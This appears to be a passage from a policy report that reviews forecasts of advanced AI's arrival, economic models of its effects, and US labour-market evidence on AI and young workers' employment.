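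In December 2025, METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 and found a horizon of nearly five hours, which is three doublings short of a 40-hour working week. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the historical doubling time at around 210 days and the 2025 doubling time at around 135 days. From December 2025, agents would reach week-long tasks in about 21 months at the slower rate (autumn 2027) or a little over 13 months at the faster rate (early 2027).

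Here the two rates give dates only about seven months apart, but the difference grows with every further doubling. The formula also cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. If an agent fails half the time, an employer cannot leave it to do a week's work unsupervised.

It is also unclear which length of task would matter. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, wanted to know when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that no task length obviously corresponds to that point, and that perhaps no finite length does.

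They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they track how fast uplift minus 1 doubles. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today, the next three doublings would make them 2, 3 and 5 times as fast.

Uplift is closer to what the group wants to know, but the data are worse. Much of the evidence comes from asking engineers how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but nobody has shown that programmers have become better at judging their own speed.

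A related method estimates the computing power needed to match the human brain and projects when developers will be able to afford it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 version gave a median date of around 2050. Later analysts put newer data into similar models and got dates around 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, so two people can use the same model and reach dates decades apart.

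### Economic models: Acemoglu's calculation

Economists use models to turn assumptions about AI into estimates of output, pay and employment. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published a calculation that became the standard low estimate. It relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a task becoming cheaper raises the whole economy's productivity by roughly the percentage saving on that task multiplied by the task's share of total spending.

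Acemoglu took about 20% of tasks in the American economy to be exposed to AI. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI cut the labour needed for a task by about 27%, and labour made up about 57% of costs. The gain in productivity is then

0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071,

or 0.71% over ten years, about 0.07 percentage points a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts this with scenarios by another economist, Anton Korinek, in which output grows by up to 18% a year.

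Most of the disagreement is about the inputs, not the multiplication. Acemoglu took his from studies of the tools that existed by early 2024, and he judged that much of the exposed work was either of low value or too hard to automate reliably. He left out new products and scientific discoveries that AI might bring. His result is best read as an estimate of what AI of that period would do if it spread slowly, and AI has changed a great deal since.

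### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek now works at Anthropic. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published a model in September that begins with the same formula. In its middle scenario, AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030, and people use it 40% of the time they do those tasks. It cuts the cost each time by 0.45 log points, or about 36%. With labour's share of income at 60%, the productivity gain is

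0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032,

or about 3%. This is more than four times Acemoglu's figure, and it arrives sooner. Most of the difference comes from the share of work done with AI, which is 12% here and 4.6% in Acemoglu's calculation.

Output rises by more than productivity because automated tasks run on machines and software, so firms invest more in both. The table combines results from the technical report, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

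| United States in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | nearly a third |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Annual growth | under 2.5% | about 4% | 15% |
| Knowledge workers' pay | slightly lower | flat | 11.5% lower |
| Unemployment | up 0.1 points | 4.6% | nearly 12% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

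In the model, AI takes over tasks only in knowledge work, such as management, sales and office jobs. Displaced workers have to look for other kinds of jobs, such as electrician or nurse, and unemployment rises because the search takes time. In the substantial scenario, 2.5% of all workers have to leave knowledge work by 2030. By then, about 1.8% have found jobs in other occupations and 0.7% have not.

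The extreme scenario requires AI that improves itself and firms that adopt it quickly. In this scenario, nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed, while pay in other occupations is 34% higher than it would have been without AI. Total labour income barely changes, because output rises by about a third but workers' share of it falls by a quarter. Owners of capital receive almost all of the gain.

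The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected growth of 3.3% and unemployment of 6% in a world where AI surpasses people at most tasks, while Anthropic's extreme scenario has growth of 15% and unemployment of nearly 12%. One reason for the gap is that Anthropic's model has rapid adoption built in, whereas the economists could expect delays. In 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Even the company's extreme scenario reaches only the lower part of that range.

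The model leaves out policy responses that would matter in a real crisis, such as extending unemployment benefits or restricting layoffs. It also leaves out falls in demand. In an ordinary recession, people who lose their jobs spend less, so the businesses they used to buy from lay off staff, and unemployment rises further. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce this spiral. It could therefore understate unemployment in the worst scenario, unless a government steps in to support spending.

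The model's assumptions about displaced workers are also optimistic. An accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage despite having no experience. Robots never improve enough to threaten the electrician's job, and there are no financial crises. Korinek and colleagues think their estimate of AI's effect on research is probably a lower bound, because they omit some of the feedback between research and automation. Other omissions could make the scenarios too pessimistic. Several economists who reviewed the work doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

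Anthropic assigns no probabilities to the scenarios, but it asked 10,980 American adults what they expect. The typical answers imply roughly the substantial scenario, while about 10% of respondents hold views in line with the extreme one. The survey helps show what the public is prepared for, but it is weak evidence about what will happen by 2030.

The most awkward result for a government is that almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues accept that the muted effects in today's data are consistent with both a modest future and the first years of an extreme one.

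### Scenarios as stories

A narrative scenario describes one possible future in detail to show how one event might lead to another. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). They wrote the story one period at a time, using trend extrapolations, war games and comments from experts, then scrapped it and wrote it again. It has two endings, a slowdown and a race.

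Detail makes a scenario easier to test but less likely to come true as a whole, because every added event is another chance to be wrong. Readers can also mistake an illustration for a forecast. *AI 2027* later added a note saying that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year can be well before the median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening.

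Scenarios can be more useful for finding out what people would do. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied widely depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since moved its dates later and then earlier. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his forecast from roughly 2027 to roughly 2030. In the spring, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. An August update changed little.

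Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the largest revision on November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the update, they also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

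The main evidence Lifland and colleagues used was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

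They then estimated the date in several ways. Extending recent trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, depending on whether they used AI's research judgment, the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated, or staff estimates of how much AI helped. They also returned to their own model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In those futures, the median date was February 2027.

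The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them use information from the same company. The February date is the least reliable because it comes from a small set of simulations that were very unlikely under the model. If the model failed to predict the speed-up because its structure is wrong, those simulations may be wrong about the future too. Lifland and colleagues offered possible explanations for this failure but reached no firm conclusion. They wrote quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they want companies to pause or slow frontier development.

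Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. The group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects further revisions, including one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain, and describes the revisions as responses to the METR report. If so, they add little independent support, and a substantial correction to METR's estimate would weaken many of them at once.

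### The track record

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Nobody can check this for forecasts of when AGI will first arrive, because that event has not happened and can happen only once. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala instead examined 95 earlier predictions of when AI would reach human level. They could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to place the event 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction. The dataset was small, and many of the predictions were informal.

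More recent forecasts include claims that people can already check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted in their scenario. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. Greenblatt thought there had been reasonable arguments for expecting AI to manage eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but progress that year was only somewhat faster than before.

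By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to AI research was five months ahead of the original scenario. They had therefore predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025 and slower progress than occurred in 2026. Their dates kept shifting even though they published their assumptions, graded themselves and updated every few months, which is more openness than most forecasters offer.

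Long-range forecasts have mostly moved earlier. The Metaculus median moved by about 37 years in only six years, so at least one of those medians was badly wrong. A revision doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was the mistaken one, because the new date may be less accurate than the old one.

Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and growth have hardly any track record. Acemoglu's ten-year forecast runs until the mid-2030s, and the first target date for both the panel and Anthropic's scenarios is 2030. Until then, nobody can say whether economists or AI experts forecast these effects better.

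### How much weight each signal can bear

Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence that policymakers commonly hear about.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | More computing does not guarantee more capability |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be caught up in a bubble |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
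| Continued gains from larger models | Medium | Assumes that current methods keep working |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to assumptions |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | No agreement between disciplines on how AI spreads |

The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date, so a highly robust signal could still mislead. The signals also may not be independent. AI companies make some of the boldest forecasts and some of the largest investments, so forecasts and investment can reinforce each other. Forecasters also read one another's work, as the response to the METR report shows.

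Still, the "low" rating for economic impact seems right, because serious economists imagining broadly similar AI have produced growth forecasts as far apart as 3.3% and 15%. Yet these are the forecasts a labour ministry would most like to rely on.

### Using a forecast without trusting its date

Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI forecasts as defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. The planners prepare without first agreeing on how probable the war is, because it is plausible, would be very damaging and would need a response that takes time to build.

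A planner can often work with a forecast much cruder than a date. Suppose a ministry would take three years to set up wage insurance, so that a system begun in January 2027 would be ready in January 2030. If a forecaster moves the expected wave of job losses from 2040 to 2035, the ministry can keep its timetable. If the forecaster moves it from 2034 to 2031, the ministry has to begin within a year. If the job losses could come in 2028, the new system would be too late, and the ministry also needs something simpler that its existing offices can run. The ministry should therefore ask forecasters how likely large job losses are before the system could be ready.

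The spread of forecasts also helps in deciding how large a system to design. The United States has a labour force of roughly 170 million, so unemployment of 4.6%, 6% and 12% would mean about 8, 10 and 20 million people out of work. A benefits agency can test whether its computers and staff could handle the highest number without believing it will happen.

Some preparations make sense on almost any timetable. Sarma and colleagues' examples are technical expertise inside government and the ability to test AI systems. Other choices depend on timing. Waiting to see how the job market changes before helping workers, for instance, makes sense only if change is slow. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to state such assumptions openly and decide in advance what would make them reconsider. In their examples, officials would have reason to revisit plans that assume a long wait if AI could complete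 software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automated more than half of AI research.

Karger and colleagues also tried the kind of conditional forecast described earlier, asking their panel what a retraining programme would do if AI progressed rapidly. The economists expected it to raise labour force participation in 2030 by one percentage point, or about 2.76 million people, but gave it only a 10% chance of being adopted. Their estimate of the programme's effect could be roughly right even if their forecast of the level of participation is wrong.

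## What labour-market and economic indicators show

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs have hardly any track record, so governments also have to watch what is already happening to workers. By late 2026, American data showed no sign of widespread job losses from AI, but employers were hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to it. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused.

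The table lists the main indicators roughly in the order they would change during a wave of job displacement. The order is inferred from how employers usually behave, because no country has yet had such a wave.

| Indicator | What it measures | When it would move | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adoption and use | How many workers and firms use AI, and for which tasks | Before any effect on jobs | Short-lived trials, survey wording |
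| Entry-level vacancies | Adverts for jobs that need little experience | Early | Interest rates, earlier hiring booms |
| Employment by AI exposure | Jobs in occupations where AI could do more or less of the work | Early for new entrants, later for everyone else | Outsourcing, remote work, industry slumps |
| Wages | Pay in exposed jobs compared with other jobs | Uncertain, because employers rarely cut pay | Inflation, changes in who is employed |
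| Unemployment | Share of the labour force looking for work | Late | Recessions, interest rates |
| Participation | Share of adults working or looking for work | Late | Ageing, longer study |
| Productivity | Output per hour worked | Late | Swings in demand, other investment |
| Labour's share of income | Part of national income that goes to workers | Late | Profits, the mix of industries |

### Jobs that employers never filled

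The cheapest way for an employer to respond to AI is to stop recruiting, which avoids redundancy pay and can be reversed if the technology works less well than expected. Entry-level vacancies should therefore fall before total employment does.

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* in November 2026. According to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*, its main estimate is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept to its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to about 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 or so missing jobs are ones that would have been added had the earlier growth continued. The researchers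 found that the shortfall came mostly from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

According to the report, the entry-level share of job adverts in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% lower in the year to June 2026 than its 2021–2026 average. The share hardly changed across the whole economy. The drop is modest. If 30% of an industry's adverts are normally entry-level, a drop of this size would reduce the share to between 27.6% and 29.1%.

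The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the choice of trend. An earlier estimate by Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, was twice as large. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* extended the growth of 2015–2019, when employment in finance, information, and professional and business services rose by 1.9% a year, and found employment about 8% below that trend. A trend starting in 2005 includes the financial crisis, so it is flatter and gives a smaller gap. Levanon's estimate also covers slightly more workers, but this explains little of the difference, since an 8% shortfall in the smaller group would still be about 2.8 million jobs.

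Neither trend shows why the jobs are missing. The report's researchers mention higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic-era hiring as other possible causes. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) likewise combines three explanations: companies correcting over-hiring, streamlining operations, and automating work with AI and other tools. To separate these causes, researchers need to know which workers employers stopped hiring.

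### The payroll study of young workers

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of over 26 million Americans. The main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. AI tools may lead employers to advertise more jobs they have little intention of filling, which would distort vacancy data but not payroll records.

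Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of how much a language model could help with each task in the job. They compared employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 they started with. They had 89, so the shortfall is

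1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19,

or 19%. The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%.

The decline came from reduced hiring. Young people became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. If employers had been replacing existing staff with AI, departures from highly exposed jobs should have risen relative to departures from less exposed ones.

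Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Anthropic Economic Index, which links a sample of conversations with the company's Claude models to the tasks that make up each job. The index separates uses that automate a task from uses that support a person who is still doing it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where automating uses were common. Supportive uses were not linked to such a fall, and among workers over 40 they were associated with slightly faster job growth. This is some of the better evidence for AI's role, because there is no obvious reason why the effects of a general slump in office work would vary with how people use Claude.

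### Separating AI from other causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early warning signs and don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect. But they did test several other explanations, and those tests show how attribution works in practice.

A drop in young people's employment could reflect a weak economy, so the researchers compare young workers in occupations exposed to AI with less exposed workers of the same age. They also compare them with older workers in the exposed occupations, because a collapse in demand for accounting or customer service should have reduced employment among experienced staff too.

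The next step is to compare occupations within the same firm, because young workers in exposed occupations may happen to work for companies that are in trouble for other reasons. Suppose an insurer cuts its young claims staff from 100 to 80 and its young maintenance staff from 50 to 45. The 10% cut in maintenance suggests that the whole company is shrinking. At that rate, claims staff would have fallen to 90, so the further fall from 90 to 80, or about 11%, is specific to claims work.

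This comparison supports the AI explanation less firmly than it once did. Earlier versions of the study led with within-firm estimates, which put the decline at 13% and then 16%. The 2026 revision still finds declines within firms for the two most exposed groups, but the precision of these estimates varies with the sample of firms, and the estimates are sensitive to how the researchers processed the data. The revision instead leads with a simpler figure of 19%, which requires no statistical model but does less to rule out trouble at particular firms as the cause.

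Higher interest rates do not appear to explain the gap, even though the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. If they did, the occupations most exposed to AI should be the most sensitive to rates, but they tend to be less sensitive. Construction trades, for example, are very sensitive to rates but have little exposure to AI. In a separate comparison, young people's employment did 17.9 percentage points worse in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and accounting for sensitivity to interest rates changed this only to 17.8. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

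Over-hiring is harder to rule out. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022, and the remaining 17 took relative employment well below its 2018 and 2019 levels. A simple correction should have stopped once employment was back to its old level, but the decline continued for more than three years. Excluding computer occupations barely changed the result, and excluding technology firms changed it only slightly.

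Researchers could also compare firms that adopt AI with firms that do not, but growing firms may be quicker to adopt it, which would make AI appear to increase employment. And if an adopter wins customers from its rivals, its staff may grow while employment across the industry falls. ADP's records are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare only states. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and fell least in the states that use it least. This fits the explanation that AI caused the decline, though states with heavy AI use differ from the others in many ways.

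### The case against the payroll result

The hardest objection to answer is that exposed occupations employ far more graduates than less exposed ones. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed fifth of occupations. The study may therefore have detected a problem that affects young graduates in general, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic.

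Brynjolfsson and colleagues' own figures partly support this objection. When they account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap falls from 18 points to 9. In their other sample of firms, it falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Among occupations where over 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young people fell overall, and the difference between more and less exposed jobs was small.

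They reply that adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect, because language models are good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. They therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the two ends of a range. Their second reply is stronger. Even in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed, which a problem confined to graduates could not easily explain.

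A general hiring slowdown could also look like an effect of AI. Everyone in the 22-to-25 group ages out of it within four years. If the group consisted entirely of people hired after turning 22, a 20% cut in hiring would shrink it by 20% in four years, even with no dismissals. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them after 22, and a hiring slowdown would reduce this age group's employment more in those jobs than in jobs that people start at 18. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that they find a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that don't require a degree.

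Another critique is that remote work may make employers less willing to train beginners. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method as closely as they could to the payroll data and still found the link. The results probably differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts instead of payroll data.

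Even if AI is responsible, the 19% may not apply to the country as a whole. In the payroll data, young people's employment growth from 2022 to 2024 was 13.2 points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was only 2.2 points, and the margin of error includes zero. The two sources agree closely within professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. Most of the discrepancy comes from education, health and public administration, where the survey recorded faster growth in the exposed jobs.

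Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the Census Bureau changed the population weights in its 2024 survey. With unweighted counts, the survey's gap widens to 4.7 points, still far below 13.2. They accept that some young people may have found similar work at employers outside their sample, which contains few very small firms. The payroll data are therefore good evidence that young people are losing ground in exposed jobs at larger, established companies, but much weaker evidence of how many young Americans are worse off.

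Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, also find that employment falls as AI exposure rises only among younger workers. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) cites similar hiring results from other researchers in the United States and Britain. Most of the objections about the cause of this pattern also apply to these findings.

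### Why national totals look calm

The Budget Lab at Yale University, working with Brookings, has found little sign of AI disruption across the labour market as a whole. Its researchers look at the occupational mix, meaning each occupation's share of all workers. If AI were eliminating jobs at scale, the share in exposed occupations should shrink. The first edition of their study, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but the faster change had begun before AI tools became widespread. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reports that the researchers also found no increase in the share of unemployed people who came from exposed occupations.

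The Budget Lab updates the analysis regularly, and the conclusion has held. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that in a later edition the researchers still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment. The occupational mix had shifted somewhat more sharply than it did after computers and the internet arrived, but not enough to mark a break with the past.

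The Yale and payroll results are compatible. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7% of the payroll sample at the start, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Those young, exposed workers were therefore about 4% of the sample, and the 11% fall in their employment reduced total employment by about 0.4%. Compared with the 10% growth among other young workers, the loss is about 0.8% of total employment, spread over more than three and a half years. Employment in the whole sample rose by 6% over the same period. Even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%, because gains among experienced workers more than offset the losses among young ones. A study of the occupational mix counts a 24-year-old programmer and a 44-year-old programmer in the same way, so it cannot detect this kind of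 change.

A freeze in entry-level hiring also doesn't show up in jobless claims or in data on people leaving their jobs, according to RBC, a Canadian bank whose economists examined the American job market for new entrants. A graduate who was never hired hasn't lost a job, and may be studying for a master's degree or working in a shop instead.

Danish data are more detailed because government registers cover every worker's employer, hours and earnings. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked these registers to surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and programmers. They compared workers who had adopted AI chatbots with those who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average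 effects larger than about 1%. Users reported saving only about 3% of their working time.

This is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on people with jobs by 2024. It is weaker evidence about beginners, because tracking the pay of current workers reveals little about applicants who weren't hired. The AI agents of 2026 can also do far more than the chatbots in the study. More recent Danish work has not overturned the result. *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) cites a 2026 paper from Denmark's central bank, based on monthly administrative records, as part of its evidence that aggregate data do not yet reflect displacement.

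### Conflicting evidence on wages

Employers who need fewer workers could also pay them less, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries moved in much the same way across exposure groups. Employers may still have cut bonuses, overtime or shares, which base salary leaves out and which are largest in some of the most exposed occupations. If a firm stops hiring juniors, average pay among its young staff may also rise because those who remain have been there longer. When the researchers followed only people who stayed with one employer, real pay had grown more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small and not specific to the young.

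In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using the Anthropic Economic Index to identify those where people use AI most. After 2023, real wage growth in these occupations was 6.7% lower, with no detectable effect on employment. They conclude that firms are taking the gains from AI by holding down pay.

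The lack of an employment effect is unsurprising, because occupational averages hide changes among young workers. The wage result is more puzzling. Office professionals are among the heaviest users of AI, yet the effect was largest for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and for service workers, and absent among top earners. Low-paid Americans had unusually large pay rises during the labour shortages that followed the pandemic, and their wage growth could have slowed as those shortages eased, even if AI had no effect.

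*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, tracks people by what they studied, so it includes those who never entered an occupation exposed to AI. Among new graduates with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors, which could explain why salaries for young programmers hold steady while people with programming degrees earn less. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (2026), the education analyst Hill judges that the new research strengthens the case for AI's role, but that the slump in technology hiring remains another possible explanation.

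The earnings of each year's graduates may be a better indicator for a government than wages in exposed occupations, because they reflect the harm to people who can't get into those occupations. However, the data arrive later, since graduates need time to look for work and report their income.

### Unemployment and participation

Unemployment is the most familiar indicator, and some proposals would use it to trigger economic support. It reached 4.6% in the United States in November 2025, a four-year high, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rising unemployment puts threat of AI competition in stark relief* (2026). Anthropic's "substantial" scenario gives the same rate for 2030, so unemployment had already reached a level consistent with a major AI transition when Atkinson and Yamco could attribute only a slight part of it to AI. The rate is a measure of how many people need help, but it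 is weak evidence of the cause.

The unemployment rate responds late. Employers who want fewer staff can first stop recruiting, then leave posts empty when people quit, and only then dismiss anyone. Unemployment could stay low through the first two steps and jump at the third, especially if a recession led many firms to restructure at once.

The participation rate, which was 62.6% in 2025, covers some of the people whom the unemployment rate misses, but it also falls as the population ages. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect a long-run decline in participation if AI progresses rapidly, but they attributed only about half of it to AI. Participation among people aged 25 to 54 would be a clearer signal because few of them are retired or studying, though it would still miss the young graduates whom AI seems to be affecting first.

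### Productivity and labour's share of income

If AI is replacing workers, firms should be producing as much with fewer people. Something like this has happened in finance, information, and professional and business services, which account for over 40% of American output but only about 20% of employment. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in these sectors had fallen by 1.9% since November 2022 while their output kept growing. Levanon thinks these sectors are the main source of a recent rise in national productivity.

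Productivity can rise for reasons other than AI, so a rise alone is not evidence of AI's effect. A bank that hired too many people in 2021 can shrink its staff without losing output, which raises its productivity even if it never uses AI. AI could also raise productivity a great deal without hurting workers, if cheaper services attract enough new customers. A government should worry more when productivity rises while labour's share of income falls, because workers are then receiving a smaller part of what the economy produces.

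In June, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which Brynjolfsson directs, launched its AI Economic Indicators to follow such changes. One of its dashboards, originally called the Takeoff Tracker and now "Transformation", tracks twelve indicators for signs of explosive growth driven by AI, in which machines do most of the work and labour's share of income shrinks. Three of the indicators come from a list that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2021.

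Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* rates each indicator by comparing its average over the past year with the values it might have taken if it had stayed around its 2010 level. The researchers simulate those values from an estimate of how much the indicator normally fluctuated up to 2019. An average in the top 5% of simulated values counts as strong evidence of takeoff, one in the next 15% as mild evidence, and one in the bottom 20% as evidence against.

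| Rating in June 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Information equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; real interest rates; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
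| Against | None |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff. Five of the twelve indicators are in the top two categories, but chance would put an average of 2.4 there if nothing had changed since 2010. The two "strong" ratings also need careful interpretation. Capital's share of income was rising long before generative AI, and the lab describes it as continuing that trend. The test compares the share with its 2010 level, so if it kept rising at its old pace, it would eventually count as strong evidence. The lab chose this rule deliberately, because a long trend towards capital could itself be part of a gradual automation of the economy. But a minister who wants to know whether generative AI has changed anything should check whether the trend has steepened.

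Productivity was "neutral", with growth no different from recent levels. This is consistent with Levanon, because a few years of strong growth in some sectors can fall well within the historical range.

These broad measures are hard to distort, since no single industry or survey can move them far, but they respond slowly. In Anthropic's scenarios, workers' share of income differs greatly by 2030 but hardly at all before 2028. A government that waited for this share to distinguish the scenarios would have little time left to prepare.

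### Who uses AI, and who holds the data

AI use should change before jobs do, so it should provide the earliest warning. But survey results conflict: in two surveys on the Stanford dashboards, the share of American workers using generative AI keeps rising towards 50%, while in a third it has fallen. Yes-or-no answers also don't show how much work people give to AI, which matters most for jobs. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish an email and someone who hands over a week's accounts to an AI agent both count as users.

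Records of actual use are more informative, which is why many researchers rely on the Anthropic Economic Index. But the index covers only one company's customers, who may differ from people who use OpenAI's or Google's models, and Claude itself classifies uses as automating or supportive. The first release covered only Anthropic's consumer app, while later ones include use through other companies' software, so part of any change over time may be due to the wider coverage. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* reports that the Yale researchers want comparable data from all the leading AI companies, including data on business use, in a form that protects users' privacy.

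Official statistics, by contrast, represent the whole country but are too slow or too coarse to follow a particular group. The American Community Survey is large enough to compare young people across occupations, but in August 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues could use it only up to 2024, while their payroll data ran to June 2026. The monthly Current Population Survey is faster, but it surveys so few young people in each occupation that its estimates are noisy. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* adds that official data are also poor at capturing jobs that new technologies create. Governments could therefore miss some of the gains from AI as well as some of the losses.

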